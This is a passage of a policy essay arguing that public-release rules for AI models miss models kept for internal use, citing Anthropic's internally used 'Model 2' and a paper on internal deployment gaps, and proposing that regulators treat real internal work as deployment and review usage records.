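A rule about public release would not cover a model that a developer keeps for itself. In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a system its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

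A strict test for public release could make internal-only use of models more common. If a regulator refused a model because the public had adequate alternatives, the developer could still use it to write code and build the next model. Customers would lose the model's benefits, while the company would keep its advantage over rivals and the public would remain exposed to any danger from its research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of public release, because a company's internal choices affect which systems it can offer later and how soon.

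Legislators could close part of the gap by applying the rule when a model starts doing real work, whether inside or outside the company that built it. They would have to define that moment carefully. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that an unclear boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment lets companies avoid obligations altogether. Testing whether Model 2 can write code might count as research, but using it every day to write its successor's code should count as deployment.

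A need test is poorly suited to a model used only internally, because the developer can easily show that its staff need a better tool. The regulator should instead ask how the public benefits from internal use, such as through repaired software or safety research, and whether a weaker model could provide the same benefits. The regulator would also need access to the company's usage records, since there would be no customer complaints or public launch to alert it to the model.
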